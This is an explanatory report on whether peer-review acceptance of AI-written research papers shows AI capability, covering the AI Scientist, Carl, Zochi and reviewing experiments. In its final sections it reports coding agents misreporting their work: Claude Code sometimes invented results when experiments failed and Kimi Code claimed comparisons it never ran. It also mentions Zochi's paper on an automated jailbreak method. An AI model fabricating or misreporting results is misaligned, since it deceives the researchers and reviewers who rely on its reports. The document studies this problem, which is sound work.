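# Acceptance by Real Audiences as Evidence of AI Capability

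## What is being claimed when an AI-made work is accepted?

AI systems write research papers, songs, novels and software, and people send these works to the same places as human work, such as conferences, publishers, app stores and music charts. Some are accepted, either by a gatekeeper or by a market. A gatekeeper is a person or body, such as a reviewer or an editor, that decides whether to let a work in. Gatekeepers accept a work when a journal publishes a paper, a shop lists an app or a software project merges a piece of code. Market acceptance is uptake, as shown by sales, streams, downloads and ratings. Developers and journalists often present acceptances as evidence of what AI can do, but the strength of that evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support.

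In late May 2025 the start-up Intology announced that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi into its main proceedings. The announcement, *Zochi Publishes a Paper*, gives the conference's acceptance rate the year before as 21.3% and places the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions by the score in its meta-review, the summary judgement that follows the individual reviews. It goes straight from this acceptance to calling Zochi "the first PhD-level agent", on the grounds that review at such venues is strict and that most doctoral students in computer science need several years to publish at one.

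### Output, reliability, job

That announcement contains three claims. The output claim is that this paper met this conference's standard. The reliability claim is that Zochi can repeatedly produce papers of that standard. The job claim, by far the largest, is that Zochi can do a researcher's work, of which a paper is only one product. Similarly, a song in the charts can be taken to show that this song found an audience, that the system can make hits, or that the system can do a songwriter's job.

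An acceptance most directly supports the claim about the quality of the output. If the reviewers did their work properly, Zochi's paper was probably good enough for ACL, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any other claim about Zochi.

Judging the reliability claim requires knowing how many papers were submitted, and the early numbers were tiny. In spring 2025, workshops at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted three of four papers by Carl, an agent built by another start-up, Autoscience. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, reported that the company compared this record with its competitor Sakana AI's one acceptance in three. Seven papers are too few to support that comparison. If the two systems were equally good and four of the seven papers were accepted,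 Carl would get at least three of those four acceptances about 37% of the time by chance.

Sakana's system, the AI Scientist, has since done worse in a larger test. *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper introducing a rival research system, put 15 papers by the second version of the AI Scientist through an automated reviewer, which accepted none. The reviewer is a language model, and the people running the test were comparing the AI Scientist with their own system, so the result deserves somewhat less weight. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the *Nature* paper on the AI Scientist, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that one of their three submissions passed review at an ICLR workshop, and they write that the system cannot yet meet even workshop standards consistently.

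The job claim relies on an inference that works well for people. When a doctoral student publishes at ACL, a reader can reasonably guess that the student can also pick a worthwhile problem, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and do it all again next year, because in people those abilities tend to accompany the ability to write such a paper. Someone has to show separately that an AI system has them, and the scores in *ScientistOne* are a reason for doubt. Across all the systems it compared, clarity scored highest (2.5 to 3.1 on a scale of 1 to 4) and soundness lowest (1.1 to 2.3). Some of the rejected papers contradicted their own data. The text of one gave delays of under a millisecond, but its results table listed 7.9 milliseconds. Readers who judge the research by the quality of the writing will overrate papers like that.

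The job claim may still be true of a particular system, but a single accepted paper is weak evidence for it, and people keep using it as evidence. The abstract of *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the preprint that reported the workshop result, moves from one successful manuscript to AI's growing capability in "all aspects of scientific research". More than a year later, *The AI Scientist* (2026), from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute with a faculty member on the project, called the work a breakthrough. A workshop on automated research at NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, lists the same acceptance first among three developments that make its subject urgent.

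### Who decides, and what it costs them to be wrong

Even the output claim means different things at different gates, because each has its own standard for "good enough." These standards fall into roughly four kinds.

Journals and conferences use expert review. A few specialists, often unpaid, read the manuscript, usually without running the code or rechecking the data. A wrong decision has little effect on them personally, though it can somewhat damage the venue's reputation. The decision matters far more to the author. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) points out that acceptance at a top AI conference can change a career. Software maintainers, who decide which changes enter a shared codebase, are also expert reviewers, but they see the code itself and have to work with it afterwards.

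Publishing houses practise commercial selection. An editor, usually with colleagues from sales, reads a manuscript or proposal and judges whether it will sell. If the house publishes a book that doesn't sell, it loses the advance and the production costs.

App stores are the familiar case of rule checking, in which a platform's staff and software compare a submission with a list of requirements. A mistake may let a harmful or fraudulent product into the store, but accepting a merely dull one hardly counts as a mistake. Self-publishing platforms check rules too. Amazon bars material it deems offensive from its Kindle Direct Publishing service and requires authors to declare AI-generated text, and neither rule depends on whether the book is worth reading.

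Compilers of charts and bestseller lists only count other people's decisions. Thousands of listeners or buyers each decide whether to risk a few minutes or a few dollars on a work, with the work and its marketing in front of them. A self-published novel on a bestseller list has passed a rule check and sold enough copies, but an editor may never have read it.

### Why people turn to acceptance at all

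The usual way to measure an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Over time, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that its scores no longer reliably separate the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the estimated standard error of that gap. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

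Saturation is harmless if the models have mastered the task, but sometimes the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with hidden tests to check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, many of which made the tests reject correct solutions. Every leading model OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks, so the scores partly reflected memorization.

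Even a sound test score doesn't show whether anybody wants the output. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, examines this question for pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a codebase. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR does not read this as a limit on what AI can do, because the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and got one try each, with no chance to respond to comments. But the result shows that test scores can substantially overstate how much AI-written work maintainers would accept.

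This is why real venues are attractive. The developer does not choose the judges, their standard was not written to suit the developer, and a new manuscript has no answer key for a model to memorise. Some benchmark builders now try to borrow that standard. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, presents a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainer would merge the code. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each change is graded against hidden tests and a list of criteria that a maintainer wrote. Applying a maintainer's standard in this way is cheaper to run and easier to repeat than seeking a real acceptance, but it gives up the independent judge.

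Lu and colleagues propose an "AI scientist Turing test" for research, in which the system's papers go through the same blind peer review as human papers. They call this perhaps the ultimate and fairest test of the work, and Sakana AI used the same label when it announced the *Nature* paper. In Alan Turing's original 1950 proposal, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

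Like Turing's interrogator, reviewers at the ICLR workshop did not know which submissions were AI-generated, though they knew some were. But the interrogator is trying to identify the machine, whereas a peer reviewer is judging whether the paper is good and may recommend acceptance even if they suspect a machine wrote it. The interrogator can also keep asking questions until an answer reveals the machine. A reviewer gets a finished document that somebody chose to submit, and at most a written reply to criticisms. Peer review is the harder test in one respect, since many papers by competent people are rejected.

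### How much of the work the AI did

"AI-made" covers a range of human involvement. A work is AI-generated if an AI system made it and people at most set the topic and chose among the outputs. It is AI-assisted if a person made it and used AI for part of the work. Amazon draws the line somewhat differently, according to the definitions quoted in GeekWire's *Amazon distinguishes between AI-generated and assisted content in new policy*. It counts text that an AI tool created as AI-generated, even if the author edited it substantially afterwards. If the author wrote the text and used AI to edit or refine it, Amazon counts the work as AI-assisted and does not require the author to declare it.

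The Zochi paper is hard to classify as either AI-generated or AI-assisted. By Intology's account, people supplied only a general research area, and the system found its own direction, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People then made the figures, fixed formatting and small writing errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the rebuttal, the reply to reviewers' criticisms, without the system's help. The text is plainly AI-generated under Amazon's rule, but the paper narrowly misses the stricter definition. The rebuttal matters more here than the figures, because replying to reviewers is part of getting a paper accepted. It seems fairest to call the research largely AI-generated and its passage through review AI-assisted. That is a real achievement, but a smaller one than passing peer review independently, as the announcement claimed Zochi had done.

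### Counting attempts and errors

A venue's acceptance rate is the share of submissions it accepts. It was 70% at the workshop that reviewed the AI Scientist's papers and 32% at the main ICLR conference the same year. A low rate usually suggests a high bar, but a venue that receives mostly hopeless manuscripts can reject nearly all of them without being strict. Autoscience's three out of four is one submitter's record, which is easy to confuse with a venue's acceptance rate.

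Any such record depends partly on how many works the system generated, and how many of those its developers submitted, for each one accepted. Intology submitted a single paper to ACL. It did not say in its announcement how many papers Zochi had produced, and an earlier version of the submitted paper had already been reviewed at an ICLR workshop.

People filter AI-made work before submitting it, picking the best outputs. Lu and colleagues filtered at every stage, and they argue that the same papers would have existed without filtering, but among others and at greater total cost. This is a sound defence of the output claim, but the reliability claim depends on those other papers.

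Gates also make mistakes. A false acceptance lets in a work that does not meet the gate's own standard, as would have happened if reviewers had accepted the paper with the 7.9-millisecond delays. A false rejection keeps out a work that does meet it. Lu and colleagues give a false-acceptance rate of 17% and a false-rejection rate of 52% for human reviewers at NeurIPS, using figures from an experiment the conference ran in 2021. These rates come from comparing reviewers' decisions with other reviewers' decisions on the same papers, so they measure disagreement, not error against a known truth. They still suggest that rejection often depends on who reads the paper.

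Acceptance can therefore mislead in both directions. It overstates a system's ability when standards are lax or when one success is reported and many failures are not. It understates that ability when a venue bars AI work, when authors don't disclose that they used AI, or when a reviewer rejects sound work. METR found this last problem when checking its own method. It gave maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without saying where the changes came from, and the maintainers approved about 68%. They lacked their usual automatic checks and rated most of the 47 as close to ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about polish. An AI-written change rejected for the same reasons would have counted as a failure.

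## Which AI-generated papers have passed peer review, and how were they chosen?

In 2025, at least 80 papers credited mainly to AI systems passed some form of peer review. Most appeared at two new conferences devoted to AI-run research. The few that competed with ordinary human submissions came from three systems: the AI Scientist, Carl and Zochi. Only the AI Scientist's developer has published how many ideas and drafts people discarded.

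### The AI Scientist's three submissions

The AI Scientist runs several commercial language models in sequence. It proposes research ideas, drops any that closely resemble published work, and writes code to test one of the remaining ideas. It runs experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main study, and ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see how much they matter. At each stage, the system tries many versions of the code, debugs those that crash, and carries the most promising one forward. It then writes the paper, including figures and citations. Each paper takes from several hours to 15 hours, according to Lu and colleagues.

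For ICLR 2025, the team chose the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on where deep learning fails and why. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment in advance. The team and the organisers limited the number of AI-generated papers to three to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The reviewers handled 43 papers in total and did not know which were AI-generated.

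One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. On the workshop's scale, a 6 means "marginally above acceptance threshold" and a 7 means a good paper. The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold.

The workshop never formally accepted the successful paper. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper that passed review, because researchers had not yet agreed on whether or how to publish such work. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected the paper at that step. Rejection seems unlikely, because the paper ranked in the top 45% of 43 submissions, roughly 19th or better, and at the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, about 30 would get in. The organisers also told the team that they would in all likelihood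 have accepted it.

The paper describes an attempt to make neural networks better at handling new combinations of familiar parts by adding a penalty during training. The penalty discourages large jumps between the network's representations of one symbol and the next. On synthetic arithmetic problems, it did not help and sometimes made performance worse.

A negative result suited this workshop. Autoscience, the company behind Carl, has dismissed it as a niche venue, while Sakana AI defends its choice on the grounds that science suffers when failures go unpublished. That is a good reason to have such workshops, but this one did not require a method that works, which matters for judging the system. At many machine-learning venues, an author has to find an improvement as well as test it competently, and finding it is often harder.

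Lu and colleagues also reviewed all three papers themselves, as if for the much more selective main ICLR conference. They concluded that one paper met the workshop's standard but none met the conference's. They thought the successful paper didn't convincingly explain why the penalty should help, and found its experiments limited. The paper also credited a well-known type of network to the wrong researchers, and about 57% of its test data overlapped with its training data.

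### How people chose the three

According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the system generated 25 ideas for the two papers on core machine learning, and people kept two. For the third paper, on applied machine learning, it generated 136 ideas and people kept one, on detecting pests. The system then made 30 experimental attempts across the three ideas and wrote 37 drafts, of which people submitted three. The successful paper began as one of the 25 core machine learning ideas, went through eight experimental attempts and was one of 24 drafts.

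The 24 drafts all described the same idea, and no author would submit every draft of a paper, so one in 37 is not the success rate. But nobody knows how many of the discarded drafts would have satisfied the reviewers, or how a paper picked at random would have done.

According to Lu and colleagues, people filtered the ideas, experiments and drafts in three steps. They first checked whether an idea fitted the workshop's call for papers and whether current language models could realistically carry it out. They then rejected experiments if the code had errors, the design did not faithfully reflect the hypothesis, or the first two stages had produced no successful result. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and excess length.

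Software could do most of that last step. The second step takes more expertise, because somebody has to understand the code well enough to see whether it runs the test described in the paper. In this respect the papers had already passed a stricter check than ordinary peer review, though the overlapping test data shows that the check was imperfect.

Sakana AI described the choice more loosely at the time, writing that the team submitted the papers it thought were the top three, considering both quality and diversity. People also contributed in smaller ways, by selecting real-world datasets for the applied paper, changing the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture and finance, and encouraging the system to repeat its experiments several times. They did not edit the manuscripts, so the papers count as AI-generated, although experts chose which ones to submit.

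A machine might have been able to do some of that choosing. The team had built an automated reviewer, also a language model. Under its default prompt, which sets the standard of a top conference, it rated all three submissions below the bar. After the team recalibrated it for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers favoured. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random pick from the three would have matched the human reviewers a third of the time, and finding the best three among 37 drafts is a much harder task.

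### Carl

Autoscience announced Carl's first acceptances in early March 2025. AI News' *Autoscience Carl: the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) says they were in ICLR's Tiny Papers track, for very short papers, and describes human involvement as minimal. Undark (2026) says more cautiously that Carl wrote the three accepted papers "with varying levels of human input".

Sakana AI gives a less flattering account, drawn from Autoscience's own technical report. People wrote the related-work section, polished the language, and edited the citations and formatting. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers anyway. Sakana AI is a competitor with an incentive to stress these points, but it links to reviews that Autoscience published. If the account is right, the three acceptances reflect the track's leniency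 more than Carl's ability.

Buntz reports that Autoscience points out that Carl's papers went through meta-review, while the paper by Sakana AI's AI Scientist did not. Both companies seem to be right about the weakness in the other's result. A completed meta-review is better evidence of a real acceptance than an average score above the threshold, which is better evidence of the reviewers' opinion.

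By late April, an improved version of Autoscience's Carl had written a full-length paper that was accepted by an ICLR workshop. The paper builds on an idea from the earlier submissions. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal representations of the first few tokens, or pieces of text. The probe predicts with 93.1% accuracy whether the model will refuse a request. According to Autoscience, people made only minor edits to citations and formatting.

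It is unknown how many full-length papers the company submitted, or how many Carl generated in either round. Carl may have generated many, since Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. The handful that went to ICLR could have been chosen in many ways, from careful expert selection to taking whatever was finished by the deadline. It is also unclear whether reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers.

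### Zochi

Of the three systems, Zochi had a paper accepted at the most selective venue. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about 20%, and another 1,392 for Findings, its secondary publication. Zochi's paper, *Tempest*, presents an automated method for getting language models to break their safety rules over a conversation. The topic suits an automated researcher because a program can run many attempts and count how often the method works.

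The previous section described the human contribution to Zochi's paper, from the figures to the rebuttal. It is less clear how Intology chose the paper. The company says it submitted only one because it judged this contribution valuable enough for peer review and did not want to burden reviewers. People therefore selected the paper, possibly from many candidates, since Intology estimates that Zochi can produce a full paper in days.

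Intology says Zochi improved the design and ran more experiments between the workshop version, *Siege*, and the ACL submission. It does not say whether the workshop reviewers' comments or its own staff guided that revision. Human researchers normally revise their papers using expert feedback, but getting a paper into ACL that way is a different achievement from getting a first attempt accepted there.

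Accounts conflict on how independently Zochi worked. Intology says people supplied only a broad research area. Lu and colleagues, who built the rival AI Scientist, describe Zochi's work as a human–AI collaboration in which people steered the experiments. Both accounts may be accurate if Lu and colleagues meant the workshop papers, because Intology calls the version of Zochi that produced the ACL paper a substantial advance on its earlier systems. Outsiders cannot easily check, since neither Zochi nor Carl is openly available. Scientific American reported the ACL result as Intology's claim and noted the human involvement.

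Intology did not say in its announcement whether ACL's reviewers knew of Zochi's role. The human researchers are the paper's authors, and Intology recommends mentioning AI systems in the acknowledgements rather than listing them as authors.

### Conferences for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system as first author and allowed people only as co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that it received 315 papers. The organisers rejected 62 without review because they were incomplete. Three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the remaining 253 on a scale of 1 to 6. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

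That is 19% of the complete submissions, close to ACL's rate, but the two conferences chose from very different pools. An automated check found at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the Agents4Science submissions. A low acceptance rate means less when so many of the competing papers may contain invented references.

The AI reviewers also differed greatly in strictness. Gemini's average score was 4.23, while GPT-5's was only 2.30. Among the 79 papers that reached an expert, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. A paper that Gemini scored 6 needed only a 3 from each of the other two models to advance. Gemini's review described one paper as groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results. Expert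 review was therefore an important part of the screening, but 174 of the 253 papers did not reach that stage.

Bianchi and colleagues asked authors to estimate the AI's share of the work at four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. This implies that roughly 7 of 59 such papers (12%) were accepted, against about 21% of the others. The organisers may be right to take the drop as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement, but with numbers this small, chance alone would produce such a gap more than one time in ten. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances.

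Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent like Carl or Zochi, and most authors relied on general-purpose commercial models. One exception at the conference was a paper from Denario, a research system. Its developers generated the paper on a laptop with very limited data, and they thought it would need a few improvements and a more reliable analysis before it could go to a journal (*The Denario project*, 2025). *The Denario project* also counts five fully AI-generated papers among the acceptances, fewer than the organisers' percentages imply, perhaps because it defines "fully" more strictly.

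The first International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS), also in 2025, accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (31.7%) and 16 of 32 human-written ones (50%). *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes the platform that handled the submissions, reports that three AI reviewers assessed each paper and a human expert made the final decision.

*AiraXiv* presents this gap as a sign that the platform filtered out weak work. This assumes that the AI-generated papers were worse, but an expert prejudiced against them would have produced the same gap. The platform also let authors revise and resubmit, and the AI reviewers generally gave higher scores the second time, so some of the 26 may have needed more than one try.

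### After 2025

ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, later accepted a paper as a talk at its main conference. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers used a system of coding agents to extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. They checked and edited the manuscript thoroughly before submitting it. They emphasise that the paper is their own work, produced with the system as a tool, which makes it AI-assisted. It was the only paper they submitted.

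The *Nature* article is the researchers' account of the AI Scientist, not a paper the system wrote. Other AI-generated papers may well have been accepted without anyone announcing it. *Scientific American* notes that journals and conferences usually lack the tools to detect AI-generated work reliably, so an author who doesn't disclose it can probably avoid detection.

Papers from newer systems have also been compared with accepted papers without being submitted to a venue. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that papers by its autonomous research system, also called ScientistTwo, scored higher on average than accepted papers from NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. Two AI reviewers gave the scores, and the ICLR comparison used only five papers. The system also started from problem descriptions and code taken from accepted papers, so other researchers had already chosen a worthwhile question. Even so, the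 result is a reason to treat the 2025 acceptances as a lower bound on what systems could do a year later.

The call for papers in AutoResearch 2026's *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists* (2026) would fill some of the gaps in these records. Authors in its AI-led track must declare the system they used, supply logs, code and prompts, and disclose how much people were involved. The listed requirements do not include the number of papers the system generated, which appears only in the first row of the table.

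| System | Venue | Acceptance rate | Generated | Submitted | Accepted | Human filtering | What reviewers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | ICLR 2025 workshop | 70% | 161 ideas, 37 drafts | 3 | 1 (withdrawn before meta-review) | Ideas, experiments and drafts | Some papers were AI-generated, but not which |
| Carl, short papers | ICLR 2025, Tiny Papers track | Unknown | Unknown | 4 | 3 | Unknown | Unknown |
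| Carl, full-length paper | ICLR 2025 workshop | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zochi | ACL 2025 main conference | About 20% | Unknown | 1 | 1 | Staff chose the paper; number of candidates unknown | Unknown |
| Various | Agents4Science 2025 | 19% of complete submissions | Unknown | 315 (253 complete) | 48 | Unknown | Every paper had an AI first author |
| Various | ICAIS 2025, AI-generated papers | 31.7% | Unknown | 82 | 26 | Unknown | Unknown |
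| The Agentic Scientist | ALIFE 2026 main conference | Unknown | Unknown | 1 | 1 | People checked and edited the paper; selection unknown | Unknown |

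## What does passing peer review certify?

Peer reviewers judge the manuscript and seldom check the code, data or references behind it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

A specialist reading only the manuscript can spot a missing comparison, a badly designed experiment, a conclusion that the results do not support, or a table that contradicts the text. But they may miss a number that no experiment produced, because it can look like any other result.

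Reviewers mostly trust that human authors ran their experiments as described. They have some reason to, since co-authors have usually seen the data and a researcher caught inventing results can lose their career. An AI system faces no such penalty, and unless its developers check the output, it may be that nobody has looked at the data. Acceptance therefore guarantees less about an AI-generated paper than about a human-written one.

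Reviewers missed fabrications long before language models could write papers. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent 304 open-access journals versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug derived from lichen. He invented the authors and their institutions, and gave the experiments flaws that he thought any competent reviewer should notice. By the time he wrote, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Most of these journals showed no sign of having reviewed the paper, so the hoax mainly exposed journals that skipped review. But about 70% of the journals that did review it accepted it.

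### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, so references are a convenient test of how closely anyone checked a paper. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. It had earlier found invented references in 50 of the 300 ICLR 2026 submissions it examined, including a few with average review scores as high as 8 out of 10.

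GPTZero profits from concern about AI text, but anyone can check whether a reference exists. GPTZero found false references in only about 1% of accepted papers, and a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's results. People probably wrote most of these papers with AI assistance. The finding still matters because several specialists read each paper and missed a false statement that a web search would have exposed, and a false result is much harder to detect.

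ICLR responded by using software to extract the references from each submission and look for them in bibliographic databases and on the web, according to its retrospective on that year's reviewing (ICLR, 2026). The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper confirmed to have an invented reference and let authors appeal. They don't say how many papers this was, but they say these cases partly explain an unusually high number of desk rejections, 779 out of 19,525 submissions. Acceptance at ICLR 2026 is therefore decent evidence that a paper's references exist, unlike acceptance at NeurIPS 2025.

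### Two committees, one paper

Even when reviewers can see everything they need, the verdict depends heavily on who they are. As chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed on 74% of papers, compared with about 64% if both had decided at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate.

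NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports disagreement on 23% of papers, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process. The analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. When a developer cites a venue's low acceptance rate, the paper did clear a higher bar, but luck probably also played a larger part in its acceptance.

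Lu and colleagues use the rates at which one committee reversed the other's decisions in this experiment as human error rates. These were 17% for rejections and 52% for acceptances. The experiment's organisers put the reversal rate for rejections at 14.9%, and the difference seems to depend on whether one counts withdrawn papers.

Such figures measure how often committees disagree, not how often they are wrong, and the 2014 results are consistent with very different error rates. Suppose that each paper either meets the standard or does not, and that both committees make mistakes independently and at the same rates. The results would then fit a conference where 52% of submissions meet the standard and each committee accepts about half of those and nothing else, so that every accepted paper meets the standard. They would fit equally well if only about 10% of submissions met the standard and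 each committee accepted all of those plus about 18% of the rest, in which case roughly 60% of accepted papers would not meet it.

Real committees probably do not err independently either. Both read the same manuscript, so a well-presented invented result would tend to fool both, which would count as agreement in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would be consistent without being correct.

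Cortes and Lawrence also estimate where the disagreement comes from. They split each review score into the quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they remove general harshness, shared quality and personal opinion account for almost equal parts of the variation (1.28 and 1.27 in their units). They do not consider all of the variation in personal opinion a defect, since some variety in taste can stop a conference from consistently rejecting one kind of paper.

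"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers had received seven years after the conference. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that could be traced to a later publication, those with higher scores received more citations. The paper concludes that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of influence and a poor measure of correctness, and a correlation is harder to detect among papers that all scored fairly well. But if the conclusion is right, acceptance shows mainly that several specialists found no decisive reason to reject the paper. That is still useful to know about a machine-written paper, particularly since many early ones failed on obvious grounds.

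### Looking behind the manuscript

In artifact-aware review, the judge sees the code, data and logs as well as the manuscript. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, used it to find out how much an ordinary review of AI-generated papers would miss. They gave three general-purpose coding agents the same light guidance and let each choose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. The agents were Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot's K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics, and together they produced 117 papers in total at about $9 each.

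Zhang and colleagues first put the manuscripts through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the paper and scores it on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45. The team also ran 100 accepted and 100 rejected human submissions to ICLR 2025 through the same reviewer, and these averaged 5.42 when weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. On this evidence, a commercial agent with minimal preparation writes papers about as good as a typical submission to a leading conference.

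The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the files behind them. They had instructions to compare every number in the tables with the saved results, check that the code did what the paper described, and search for the references online. Average scores fell for every agent's papers. The researchers also inspected each paper and its files, two people to a paper, and concentrated on what they could verify.

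| Agent | Manuscript-only score | Artifact-aware score | Results or methods do not match the files | False references | Experiments too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% of papers | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

A mismatch could be a reported number that differed from the saved result, or a component described in the paper but missing from the code. Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Claude Code occasionally invented results when an experiment failed. False references included real works cited with badly wrong details as well as invented works.

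Codex reported its work much more honestly than the other two agents, but often by attempting less. Many of its papers were self-described pilot or feasibility studies that tested an idea on too little data to settle anything. The reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's, but when reviewers could also see the files, the two agents' scores were almost equal. A conference that judged only the manuscripts would therefore have favoured Claude Code, which misreported its work six times as often as Codex.

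Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reaches the acceptance bar of a top venue. The evidence of misreported results is strong because it comes from comparing numbers with files. The conclusion about the acceptance bar is less secure because the guidelines for the artifact-aware reviewers set acceptance at 8, while the accepted ICLR papers in the comparison averaged only 6.54 from their human reviewers. At least one paper by Claude Code, on making image-recognition models more efficient, averaged 6.

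Human papers did not go through the artifact-aware review, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen. Some human researchers also describe experiments inaccurately or leave code that contradicts the paper. It would be surprising if 31% of accepted ICLR papers had the kind of mismatch found in Claude Code's, let alone 77%, but stricter reviewers could still account for part of the fall.

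### How much an AI reviewer can tell

The manuscript-only score is also less trustworthy than its two decimal places suggest. The Stanford reviewer gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, whereas the gap for human reviewers of the same papers was 1.52. If the AI scores for accepted and rejected papers each roughly follow a bell curve, their spread means that a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

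This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. A new set of human reviewers would have produced a smaller gap. The two committees' scores in the 2014 experiment had a correlation of 0.55, which suggests that the gap would be around 0.8 points, still about three times the AI reviewer's.

The AI reviewer scored Claude Code's papers slightly above the average human submission, but its written reviews favoured acceptance less often for them than for papers that ICLR had rejected. Zhang and colleagues read each review and classified it as favouring acceptance or rejection. The reviews favoured acceptance for 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, 52% of those it had rejected and 41% of Claude Code's. Zhang and colleagues think that the reviewer gives too much credit for plausible ideas that wouldn't work, polished presentation and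 frank negative results.

The automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for the AI Scientist is similarly lenient. On papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training, it accepted 52% of those that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. For human reviewers, the two error rates are reversed, at 17% and 52%. Lu and colleagues describe the automated reviewer's performance as comparable to that of human reviewers, and both have a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 66%.

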